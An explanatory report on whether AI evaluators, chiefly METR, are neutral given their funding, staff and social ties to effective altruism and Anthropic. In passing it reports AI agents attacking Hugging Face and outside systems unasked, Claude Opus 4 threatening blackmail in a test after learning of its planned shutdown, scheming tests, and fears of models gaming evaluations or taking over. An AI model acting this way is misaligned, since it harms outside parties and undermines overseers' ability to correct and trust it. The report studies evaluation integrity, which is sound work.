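# Shared community, shared assumptions and the neutrality of AI evaluation organisations

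## What is the dispute about, and who are the parties?

AI evaluation organisations (evaluators) work outside the AI companies and measure what advanced AI models can do and how risky they are. Companies, governments and forecasters use their results. Several of the best-known evaluators came out of the same social and philanthropic circles as the people who warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Critics say this background makes the evaluators partisan. Some accuse them of finding danger because they already believe in it, and others accuse them of going easy on companies whose staff they know. Most of the argument in 2026 has concerned one American nonprofit, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter").

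### The events of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called on his own industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI systems had begun to do a growing share of the work of building their successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and speed, and governments to seek some coordination with authoritarian states. First, though, he wanted each leading company to take in "embedded evaluators", outsiders with continuing, employee-like access who would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors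 whom regulators place inside banks. He named METR as an example and immediately committed Anthropic to this step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

As Business Standard recounted, METR had already investigated the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research, another nonprofit, and Amodei linked to its findings when he described the swarm. In the same week as the essay, Anthropic also announced that METR would spend eight weeks investigating four incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked into outside systems, as described in The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026). It was fair for journalists to look into the fact that METR had supplied part of the evidence for alarm and stood to gain a larger role from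 it.

The *New York Post* did so within days. According to The Blaze, a conservative outlet openly hostile to effective altruism, the *Post* reported that METR had split off from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose head, Paul Christiano, had once shared a house with Amodei and worked with him at OpenAI. It also reported that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, had close ties to effective altruism as a student, and that METR's chief scientist and several other staff came from the University of Oxford, supposedly a hub of the movement. Time spent at Oxford is barely evidence of anything. The shared house is a real personal tie, although it connects Amodei to the former head of METR's parent organisation.

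Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, went much further on 14 September. Bass (2026) claimed that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz put Anthropic shares, worth over $7 billion by Bass's estimate, into his foundation, Good Ventures, which pays for much of the ecosystem around METR. Bass concluded that METR cannot afford to let Anthropic fail, and added that the people at all these organisations belong to "the same community". The post drew nearly five million views. Protos repeated the allegations in *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* but said it had not checked them. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, replied in the same article that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. METR's published list of supporters names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, but METR acknowledges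 that the list is incomplete, and the list does not rule out money that arrives through intermediaries.

The reverse complaint followed on 16 September, when Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR is not one because it is too close to the company, has too few staff, and holds no power over Anthropic that Anthropic could not withdraw. A day later, Crozier (2026) made a related accusation against organisations that warn of AI's harms, in the *Washington Examiner* article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. The suspicion was older than any of these articles. In 2025 the AI scientist Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture (bending regulation to its own advantage) by using questionable studies to frighten legislators into rules that would shut out open-source competitors, as The Decoder reported in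 *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. The new claim in September 2026 was that the supposedly independent evaluators belong to the same scheme.

METR's public answer relies on its rules about money and disclosure. It says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, that it cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones, and that it will disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it has not managed to remove. It acknowledges that the companies give it large amounts of free model use. It also acknowledges personal ties. Gyges quotes its statement that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some company staff. The two sides agree on a fair number of facts but disagree about what follows from them.

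By late autumn the question had practical consequences. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomed the choice of partners but said the access fell short of what Altman had promised. The same month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed writing embedded evaluators into law.

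### The communities

The rationalist community is the network around the discussion website LessWrong and related groups. Its members try to reason well by noticing their own biases, putting probabilities on their beliefs and revising them as evidence comes in. The community worried about risk from AI from early on, largely because of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. According to *Transformer*'s *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many prominent AI safety researchers credit his writings with drawing them into the field at a time when most academics thought it fringe. The field therefore grew up largely outside universities, and *Transformer* suggests that it may have missed some of their strengths as a result. The magazine is not an outsider either, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving, according to its *Editorial standards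 and ethics*.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. Its early donors focused on helping the world's poorest people. Many members later concluded that AI could bring enormous benefits or wipe out humanity, and part of the movement's funding now goes to reducing AI risk. EA shares many people with the rationalist community, which emphasises careful reasoning, but a person can belong to one and not the other. Neither has a real membership list, so "ties to EA" can refer to a chief executive's involvement as a student, a current donor, or the marriage of Amodei's sister Daniela to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving.

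AI-risk advocates are people or groups who publicly argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that action is needed. The term describes what someone argues for, so it includes people from both communities. Yudkowsky is an advocate, and by this definition so is Amodei, who runs a company that builds the technology and fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet. METR is a borderline case. It writes that humanity could lose control of AI systems and that the world needs "evidence-backed early warnings", but the work it describes is measuring and publishing.

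### The evaluators and what they produce

METR began as a team inside ARC, a nonprofit that works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, started the team in 2022. It went by the name ARC Evals until it became independent; it announced the split in September 2023. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) adds that its staff include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the companies whose models it tests. Five other organisations serve as comparison:

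- Apollo Research tests whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, which researchers call scheming.
- Epoch AI tracks trends in AI computing power and capability and runs difficult benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems), such as FrontierMath.
- Redwood Research studies how a company could use a model safely even if the model were trying to get round its safeguards.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models for dangerous capabilities; it is also a partner and a funder of METR.
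- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's evaluation centre, tests models for national-security risks and works with companies on voluntary standards.

METR's time horizon is the best-known product of any of these organisations. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software and research, runs a model on the same tasks, and works out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The model itself may need only minutes, and the figure does not mean that it can do half of all hour-long jobs. METR found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months over six years, which Business Standard describes as important to forecasts of when AI could transform society.

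Most of METR's work does not produce a single number. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to their chains of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. The report assesses whether AI agents inside a company could deliberately cause harm, and it sorts its findings by means, motive and opportunity. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces METR's outline. Each company also received a private report. METR's blog also lists a review of Anthropic's own report on sabotage risk, a review of OpenAI's test methods for its open model gpt-oss, and advice to the White House science office.

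METR's evaluations carry much more authority than they once did, so any slant in them matters much more. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR insisted that nobody should think it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It described that early work as informal pilots under confidentiality agreements, with no right to disclose the findings and no formal expectation that they would affect a release. Under the October 2026 terms, Anthropic can demand narrow redactions to what METR publishes but cannot veto its conclusions.

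### Recursive self-improvement

Some critics trace the supposed slant to a belief in recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build still better ones, with little or no human help.

Suppose a company needs twelve months to build a model. That model does enough of the programming and testing that the next one takes eight months, and its successor cuts the following round to a little over five. If every round takes two-thirds as long as the one before, all the rounds together take less than three years, however many there are, since 12 + 8 + 5.3 + … approaches 12 / (1 − 2/3) = 36 months. But if each advance is harder to find than the last, or if progress has to wait for chips and slow experiments, the ratio can rise back to one. The company then gets a new model every twelve months, as before, even though AI does much of the work. Believers and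 sceptics can agree that models write a large share of the code and still disagree about the ratio.

People also use "recursive self-improvement" for different degrees of the same thing. In September Amodei wrote that it was already "starting to happen" across the industry, but in November he proposed speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement". He seems to distinguish models that speed up human researchers from a loop that hardly needs them. We therefore don't learn much from hearing that an evaluator "believes in recursive self-improvement" unless it also says which degree it expects and how soon.

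### Conflict of interest, prior belief and measurement bias

The dispute mixes several claims that need different evidence. A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal tie that could give an evaluator a stake in the result. A prior belief is what the evaluator thought likely before measuring, and someone with no stake can hold one. A measurement bias is a systematic difference between the reported and true values, unlike random error, which raises results about as often as it lowers them.

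A butcher weighing a joint of beef earns more if it is heavy, and from long experience he expects this one to weigh more than two kilos. The scale shows 1.84 kilos. If an inspector has checked the scale and the customer can see the display, the reading is right, whatever the butcher hoped or expected. If the scale drifted fifty grams too high, a stranger with no stake or expectations would read the same wrong weight. The butcher still chooses which joint to weigh, just as researchers choose which questions to study, so a belief can influence what someone measures without making any answer wrong.

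Evaluating AI leaves more room for bias than using a sealed scale, because evaluators choose the tasks, the prompts, the tools and the rule for counting a success, and their hopes or expectations could affect each choice. But the example does show that even if every link in the money chain Bass described were sound, the September accusations would establish only a conflict of interest. To show measurement bias, someone has to point to a reported value and give a reason to think the true value differs.

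Gyges has a better argument, because it does not depend on any number being wrong. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Auditing has such rules because outsiders usually cannot redo an audit, so they check the auditor instead. Outsiders also cannot check much of what an embedded evaluator sees. It is less clear how close a tie has to be to matter. *Transformer* bars a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company from covering that company directly, but does not disclose friendships.

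The accusations also imply different errors. Loyalty to Anthropic should make METR's findings on Claude too reassuring, while a fixed belief in catastrophe should make its findings on every company's models too alarming. Bass makes both accusations, saying that METR is alarmist about AI in general but protects Anthropic. The two are compatible, but together they imply that METR treats Anthropic visibly better than other companies. Evidence that METR is equally alarmist about every company would not support the combined claim.

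Some criticism of the measurements themselves comes from an evaluator. In July 2025 AISI reported that many tests for scheming relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. In one much-publicised study, Anthropic's own researchers gave models access to a fictional user's emails, which revealed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had removed the gentler options one by one, for instance by putting the chief executive on a plane, out of reach. The finding is true of that scenario but is not an estimate of how often models blackmail people, although much of the press coverage gave that impression.

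An evaluator is neutral in fact if its interests and beliefs do not alter its results. Its perceived neutrality is how impartial a given audience considers it, and audiences differ. The Blaze told its readers that METR was "not as independent as advertised". Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic requires real independence of its evaluators, with no shares in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. Anthropic gave METR its highest level of access. Neither judgement measures METR's accuracy, and Anthropic's comes from the company being assessed. CNA reports that experts worry because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

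Measures that serve one kind of neutrality can hurt the other. METR's disclosure of its staff's friendships helps readers judge its work, but Gyges also used it as the first piece of evidence against METR.

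## How much do the communities and the evaluation organisations overlap?

The overlap is large, but its size depends on how it is measured. At one point about half of METR's staff had some history in AI safety circles, though only a handful had held a full-time technical job in the field. METR is funded partly by funders linked to effective altruism (EA) and partly by ordinary philanthropy, and its list of supporters gives no amounts. Epoch AI visibly depends on the largest EA-linked funder, although its director is openly sceptical about much of the case for AI risk.

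### People

In an online discussion about which organisations had absorbed the AI safety field's scarce talent, a METR employee wrote that only around two or three of METR's current staff had worked full time on technical AI safety before joining. A critic disagreed, having recognised about half the names on METR's staff list as people who had been around the AI safety scene for four to eight years, and listed fourteen of them.

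Many of the critic's examples were public roles. Ajeya Cotra had worked on AI at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) since at least 2018, and Jasmine Dhaliwal had been its chief of staff for a year. Kit Harris had spent seven years at Longview Philanthropy, another EA-linked funder, where he led grant investigations in AI and biosecurity. Hjalmar Wijk had been a summer fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2019, and Thomas Kwa had done research there in 2022. Nikola Jurkovic had worked on AI safety projects as a student at Harvard.

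The employee rejected most of the names on the critic's list. Wijk had come from a doctorate and Jurkovic from an undergraduate degree. Dhaliwal and Harris had not done technical work, and METR's Chris Painter had worked on AI safety only part-time. The employee did count Lawrence Chan, who had worked at Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and added David Rein, whom the critic had missed, as the clearest case. The employee also conceded that an earlier wording of the claim was overstated.

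Both counts can therefore be right about the same people. The critic counts Wijk because of his fellowship, while the employee leaves him out because he had never held a full-time safety job. The employee wanted to know whether METR had drawn experienced researchers away from other safety work, and a summer fellowship hardly matters for that. The critic's looser definition is more relevant to a dispute about shared assumptions, because someone who spends a summer at MIRI has probably thought about AI risk for a while before measuring anything at METR.

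It still doesn't measure belief. People can spend years around a community and reject much of its thinking, and a newcomer may have already read the same arguments and accepted them all. The critic also relied on recognising names, which favours people who are active online or have worked in the same places as the critic.

By contrast, the employee named thirty people at Anthropic who had worked on technical safety elsewhere, most of them for years at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and expected to be wrong about roughly two. By the strict definition, far more of the field's experienced researchers have gone to Anthropic than to METR, which assesses Anthropic. I think this is a more serious problem for outside evaluation than the EA histories of individual METR employees. An evaluator with the same background as the company's safety staff can still catch a broken promise or a concealed incident,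 but it is less likely to catch a mistake that both make for the same reason.

Some of this overlap is hard to avoid. In an appeal for donations, METR said it has to hire people who might otherwise work at the leading AI companies, because the companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on fine details of how they train their models. According to Transformer, METR has hired people from Coefficient Giving, Longview and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation linked to EA, as well as former company employees. The network also extends into government. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, later became head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

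Hiring through acquaintances keeps the circle small. Alex Altair, an independent researcher choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it is "so much easier" to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, requires new members to earn the trust of existing ones, even if they work on alignment professionally. When David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they avoided the usual machine-learning venues, one common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

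The AISI researchers who criticised scheming tests in 2025 linked this social structure to the quality of the research. They compared the field to the study of ape language fifty years ago, when researchers who hoped to find language over-interpreted what the apes did. In a passage quoted by Transformer, they wrote that most papers claiming to find "rogue" behaviour come from a small, overlapping set of authors in a close community that already considered superhuman AI possible in the near term. They warned of "researcher bias and 'groupthink'", while accepting that most of the researchers were sincerely worried. The passage gives a plausible reason to expect bias but doesn't prove it in any particular result.

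### Money

METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the initiative raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project between METR and the research institute RAND to develop and use tests for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of that was for METR. The Audacious Project pools contributions from several donors, so knowing that the grant came through it doesn't identify who provided the money.

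The sums have since grown a lot. In August 2026 METR announced $71 million of new commitments over six months. Protos annualised this to $142 million, which assumes that donors will keep making commitments at the same pace. A commitment can also cover several years, so neither figure is METR's annual budget. METR also reportedly received $10 million through RAND. Since RAND was the partner in Canary, adding this to the total risks counting some of the money twice.

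The Survival and Flourishing Fund is a much smaller source. It distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic. A panel of recommenders estimates how much good additional money would do at each applicant, and Tallinn decides how much weight to give each recommender. In 2025 the panel included Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, who lead MIRI, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $548,000 for METR, including a $428,000 matching pledge that Tallinn would pay only if other donors gave too.

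The same round recommended about $1.6 million for MIRI and $2 million for the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of very rapid AI progress. So one funder supports both advocates of the view that AI could be catastrophic and an evaluator whose results bear on that view. But METR's share was under 2% of the $34 million round. Even if Tallinn paid all of that share, it would be less than 1% of the $71 million announced a year later, so METR could lose the money without much difficulty. The round also supported RAND, the Foundation for American Innovation (a think tank) and a Cornell University laboratory, so a grant from the fund is poor evidence that the recipient shares MIRI's views.

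The best-documented financial link between Dustin Moskovitz's foundation and METR is through ARC. Open Philanthropy first recommended $265,000 for ARC, and Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center* records a further $1.25 million over two years, awarded in November 2022. Both grants were for general support, so ARC could choose how to spend them. METR was a team inside ARC at the time.

METR has stated that this money was kept separate from its own work. That may be true of the accounts, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a grant that pays one team's salaries frees other money for a neighbouring team. The grants can't support the most dramatic version of the accusation, though. Protos cites Forbes for the claim that Moskovitz and his wife moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, more than two years after the second grant, so the later value of those shares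 did not pay for ARC in 2022.

Later events are harder to establish. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing, which Protos examined, reports $10.1 billion in assets and lists hundreds of public stocks, but it groups private holdings into generic categories and doesn't name Anthropic. Moskovitz says that the couple's Anthropic shares are entirely in their foundation and bring them no personal benefit. The beginning of Bass's chain is plausible, but its end is undocumented, because METR does not list Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving among its supporters.

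Among the supporters METR names, Longview and Effektiv Spenden, a German donation platform, run pooled funds and have roots in effective altruism (EA), while the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences have no such roots. METR also thanks individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the software entrepreneur Dylan Field, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. EA-linked funders are a minority of the names, but their share of the funding could be larger, since one large donor can give more than ten small ones. METR used to be open to limited donations from individual employees of AI companies, but it now refuses them.

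### What a map of connections can prove

The most systematic attempt to map these relationships is *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), which appeared on 28 November 2026. It examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that had just published an open letter on how embedded evaluators should work. The letter says companies should rely on evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman, who regards predictions of human extinction as crank claims, doubts that most of the forum's members qualify.

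Bak-Coleman's interactive map shows how money and jobs connect billionaires, AI companies, charities and evaluators, and readers can trace a connection back to its source. He points to Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who was earlier a founding adviser at Transluce, another evaluator. Page Hedley, who co-founded the evaluator Guidelight, had been a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and had run the AI programme at Longview. Bak-Coleman names the Center for Democracy and Technology as one of a few exceptions to the pattern. He says that the map is far from exhaustive, that he used AI extensively to make it, and that he welcomes corrections.

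A well-sourced link shows that someone held a job or that an organisation made a payment, but not that the payment was large, that the relationship still exists, or that anyone used it to influence a result. Tallinn's conditional pledge to METR and Coefficient Giving's $22.7 million grant to Epoch AI in October 2026 are both links, but losing the grant would hurt Epoch far more than losing the pledge would hurt METR.

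Longer chains are even weaker evidence. In a small field where people change jobs often, almost any two organisations will be two or three steps apart, so we learn little from finding a path between METR and Anthropic unless we know how often such paths connect organisations that nobody suspects. METR is also one step away from Pew, but nobody infers that it holds Pew's opinions. The map would be more informative if compared with a similar one for another specialised field, such as the auditors and security firms that test banking software.

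Bak-Coleman is right that perceived independence depends on the whole structure rather than any single link, and this is his strongest point. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell, and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" funded groups that called themselves independent inspectors. Most people would be suspicious without waiting for proof of interference. The comparison is less helpful for predicting the direction of any bias. An oil company that pays for research wants to hear that oil is safe, but many AI safety donors give because they fear the technology, and some of them also own part of a company that builds it. Those two motives could bias an evaluator in opposite directions.

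A company that replaced METR with another member of the forum would often be choosing from the same pool of people and funders. The change might still be worthwhile, because a second team can catch the first one's errors, but it wouldn't add much outside perspective.

### The shared office

The most literal overlap is at METR's workplace, Constellation, where employees of AI companies also work. The disclosure that Gyges quotes doesn't say how many there are or which companies they come from. If they come from several, the arrangement is a reason to worry that METR is too close to the industry in general, but it wouldn't explain why METR would prefer Anthropic to OpenAI.

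A shared building certainly provides casual contact. An evaluator can hear over lunch that a test is out of date, or that a company has changed its training methods, months before anyone publishes it. This contact also makes some opinions feel normal. Transformer describes funders and researchers who live and work in the same handful of buildings in a few cities, and argues that groupthink can pass for truth under those conditions. It also grants that the field needs the close collaboration that these connections allow.

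Since October, some METR staff have also had desks inside Anthropic, on terms both sides have agreed. These embedded evaluators have to be in the building to do their job. Evaluating a model doesn't require sharing an office at Constellation, so METR could end that arrangement and keep its access. It would lose some useful conversations, but it would also remove one of the first facts its critics cite.

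### How METR compares with other evaluators

METR's ties to the community are not unusually close for its field, and the organisations furthest from that community have interests of their own. ARC Prize takes its name from a reasoning test, not from the Alignment Research Center.

| Evaluator | Origin | Public links to the AI safety network |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit; began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center | Staff from Coefficient Giving and Longview; money from Longview's funds and Tallinn |
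| Apollo Research | Founded to test models for scheming | Belongs to a field that relies mainly on donors worried about AI |
| Redwood Research | Nonprofit founded to work on AI safety | Same donor base; a former employee works at METR; joint investigation with METR |
| Epoch AI | Nonprofit founded to study trends in AI | Coefficient Giving is by far its largest listed donor |
| Transluce | Nonprofit research laboratory | A METR board member was a founding adviser |
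| UK AI Security Institute | Government body | Funds METR and works with it |
| ARC Prize | Nonprofit built around the AI researcher François Chollet's reasoning tests | Its founders did not come from an EA or AI safety organisation |
| Scale AI | Company that sells training data and evaluation to AI developers | Built the test *Humanity's Last Exam* with the Center for AI Safety, a risk-advocacy group |

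Evaluation organisations that began outside the network aren't necessarily neutral. Scale AI, for example, sells services to companies whose models it ranks, and in 2025 Meta, which builds such models, bought almost half of it. The UK institute doesn't depend on donors, but it answers to a government that has its own reasons to want AI investment or to appear in control of the risks. I would trust a finding more if METR, ARC Prize and the UK institute all reached it than if three members of the AI Evaluator Forum did, because the first three have fewer reasons to make the same mistake.

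### Disagreement inside the network

If shared funding and friendships produced a shared opinion, Epoch AI should hold it, because few organisations in this dispute could have more to lose by displeasing an EA-linked funder. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more. The gifts from Coefficient Giving since June 2022 add up to about $47.8 million, roughly 96% of all the donations for which Epoch gives an amount.

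Yet Jaime Sevilla, who co-founded and runs Epoch, has publicly said that he became more sceptical of AI risk as he learned more about it. On balance he supports faster AI development. He worries less about a violent takeover by AI than about a few people gaining too much power, or humanity gradually losing its influence. He stresses that these are his own views and that his colleagues' views vary. Epoch is officially neutral on whether AI progress is good, and it makes no policy recommendations.

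In April 2025 three Epoch employees, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, left to found Mechanize, a start-up that builds simulated workplaces, tests and training data so that AI can learn to do every job in the economy. They want this to happen as soon as possible because they expect it to create enormous wealth.

Many effective altruists were angry. Some thought it was plainly bad for people from a safety-focused organisation to speed up the technology. One commenter asked whether Epoch ought to return unspent donations if its outlook had changed since it raised the money. Others answered that Epoch had never been a safety organisation and that its staff had for years argued openly against the usual case for AI risk. The episode supports both sides a little. Staff could dissent publicly, but part of the community treated this as a kind of betrayal, which might have discouraged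 junior researchers who depended on the same funders from dissenting themselves.

Coefficient Giving, the main funder, doesn't seem to have punished Epoch. More than half of the $47.8 million arrived in 2026, long after Mechanize had launched and Sevilla had explained his views. Coefficient Giving may want reliable data and not mind who collects it. Sevilla has pointed out that some of the best-known forecasts of rapid and dangerous progress draw heavily on Epoch's work, even though he disagrees with them, so a funder worried about AI could find Epoch useful without agreeing with its director. But one case isn't enough to tell how Coefficient Giving would react to an evaluator that published reassuring results year after year.

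Epoch AI's most criticised tie was to a company, OpenAI, which paid for the development of FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Most outsiders learned of this only around the turn of 2025, after Epoch had published the benchmark. An AI company has a commercial interest in how its own models score on a test, and that interest is unrelated to effective altruism. Epoch now promises to disclose research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. It also lists as clients Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic and METR, for which it worked on a software engineering benchmark in 2025. It invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, so it would gain financially if the industry boomed.

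Researchers inside the network disagree about methods too. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety and one of the field's most prominent risk advocates, has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model computes its answers from its internal parts) "misguided". Transformer reports that he blames the preferences of Anthropic's leadership and associated grant-makers, which is close to what outside critics say about money and influence.

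These disputes show that the network doesn't impose one opinion about how dangerous AI is, but they are weaker evidence against a shared assumption about how capable it will become. Sevilla and the founders of Mechanize reject much of the case for catastrophe but still expect AI to transform the economy, though not necessarily within a few years. A researcher who fears that transformation and one who is trying to bring it about could both be too ready to believe a high score.

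## Do the evaluators believe in recursive self-improvement, and does that decide what they measure?

METR's senior staff say openly that AI speeding up AI research is the danger that worries them most, and this worry helps decide what they test. Critics tend to imply, without quite arguing, that it also changes METR's results, which is a separate claim.

### What the critics say

A critic could argue that the evaluators began with a belief, formed years ago, that AI would start building better AI and that humanity might not survive the result. They founded an organisation to watch for this, chose tests that resemble AI research, and drew a chart on which progress looks like a steady exponential. Journalists and officials now treat the chart as independent support for the belief that led to it. The critic could add that whenever the evidence is unclear, the people interpreting it already expect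 a particular answer.

Neither Bass nor The Blaze claimed that a belief in recursive self-improvement decides what evaluators measure. Bass came closest, describing an "ideological monoculture" in which warnings grow louder "independent of objective facts", but blamed the money from Anthropic's shares rather than a belief. The Blaze wrote that METR's ties to effective altruism "create opportunities for evaluation bias", but did not attribute that bias to an opinion about self-improvement.

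The clearest description of the belief comes from Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and says he speaks only for himself. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written after METR published its findings on Anthropic in November 2026, Ball responds to members of the safety community who said the findings made them feel physically ill. He traces their reaction to a worldview in which recursive self-improvement inevitably leads to humans losing power, and he worries that this fear will produce policies that treat any use of AI in AI research as a sickness. But he is criticising the reaction, not the study, which he considers good evidence that AI is helping to make better AI. He also grants that people with this worldview have been right about a lot so far. The full accusation requires combining Ball's account of the belief with Bass's distrust of the evaluator.

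### What the evaluators say

In its mission statement, METR promises "scientific methods to assess catastrophic risks" from AI systems' autonomous capabilities, so that people can make good decisions about AI development. METR's staff talk about self-improvement, although the mission statement doesn't mention it.

David Rein, a METR researcher who co-wrote the time-horizon study, discussed recursive self-improvement in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025. METR's main worry at the time was that AI systems would take over most of the labour of AI research and that progress would then accelerate sharply. One company could gain enormous power as a result, and safety checks could fail unnoticed, for instance because a new model understood exactly how its developers were testing it. Rein was unsure whether such an acceleration was possible,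 because AI research also needs chips and data, which might run short.

Rein was also unsure how anyone would recognise the moment. He suggested becoming much more concerned when the time horizon reaches roughly 40 hours, a working week. But he had lost some confidence in this threshold after a METR experiment found that AI tools slowed open-source developers by about 20% on average. He added that METR's staff disagree even about how good current systems are.

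Barnes sounds more certain. *The most important graph in AI right now*, a summary of her interview with 80,000 Hours, reports that she thought models could already do "meaningful work" on improving themselves and that she wouldn't be surprised if they could soon do so autonomously. When asked in the interview about the weaknesses of current tests, she also questioned the comforting idea that models can do routine engineering but can't invent anything. She said a lot of human invention consists of noticing that a method from one paper fits another problem, and the models have read all the papers.

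But her case for METR's work doesn't depend on catastrophe being likely. She considers even a 1% risk of an AI takeover far too high, and expects most people to agree that getting the benefits of AI sooner isn't worth that risk. Someone could accept this argument and still think recursive self-improvement will probably never happen.

By November 2026 some of METR's staff were more alarmed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, by then at METR, as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". A naive extrapolation assumes that nothing slows progress. Cotra expects that AI systems produced by such a feedback loop could easily defeat humanity in a conflict. She also said the debate urgently needed more and better concrete evidence.

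These people don't all mean the same degree of self-improvement. Ball, much like Amodei, distinguishes weak recursion, in which a technology helps people make better versions of it, from strong recursion, in which it plans and builds its successor by itself. Weak recursion is very common. Smiths used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. Ball knows of no case of strong recursion, and he sees almost no evidence that AI has reached it.

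*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) makes a different distinction, between the belief that AI will soon automate AI research and the belief that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Tom Davidson studies this subject at the research nonprofit Forethought and takes the danger very seriously. METR's findings on Anthropic made him much more confident that automation will come soon. They changed his mind only slightly about whether a shortage of chips will hinder that acceleration, and he still considers an intelligence explosion far from inevitable, a doubt Rein shared a year earlier.

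### Four claims in one accusation

The accusation combines four claims:

1. METR's staff believe in recursive self-improvement.
2. This belief led them to found or join METR.
3. It decides which questions they study.
4. It alters the answers they get.

The interviews are good evidence that senior staff hold some version of the belief, but three people are too few to show how common it is across the whole organisation.

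Worry about AI catastrophe also seems likely to have drawn many of them to METR, given the mission statement, Barnes's argument about the 1% risk, and the staff who came from organisations devoted to AI risk. It is harder to tell how much of that worry was about self-improvement in particular. When 80,000 Hours introduced Barnes, it also credited METR with measuring whether a model could copy itself and survive on the internet against people's wishes. Either motive would be unremarkable, since people rarely set up an organisation to test for a danger unless they think it might be real.

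The critics have better evidence in comments a METR researcher made in an online discussion, though the researcher stressed that these were personal views. The researcher wrote that AI companies already believe in recursive self-improvement and are trying to achieve it, but the public doesn't believe in it. METR therefore wants to tell the public what the companies believe, including that self-improvement could be technically feasible within a few years. An organisation with a message has some reason to prefer results that support it. However, the researcher's message also included the limitation that models could do tasks of a couple of hours only under favourable conditions.

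The forum post *What's the deal with evals* attributes a similar hope to the people who fund this work, that good measurements might convince policymakers a warning sign is real and not just a feeling. Its author doubts that careful measurement would win the competition for attention.

METR's staff could believe in recursive self-improvement, join because of that belief, choose their questions because of it and hope to persuade the public, and every figure they publish could still be correct. Measurement bias would mean that the belief alters the answers, and quotations about motives can't establish that. A critic would have to show, for example, that METR had changed a scoring rule because a result was disappointing.

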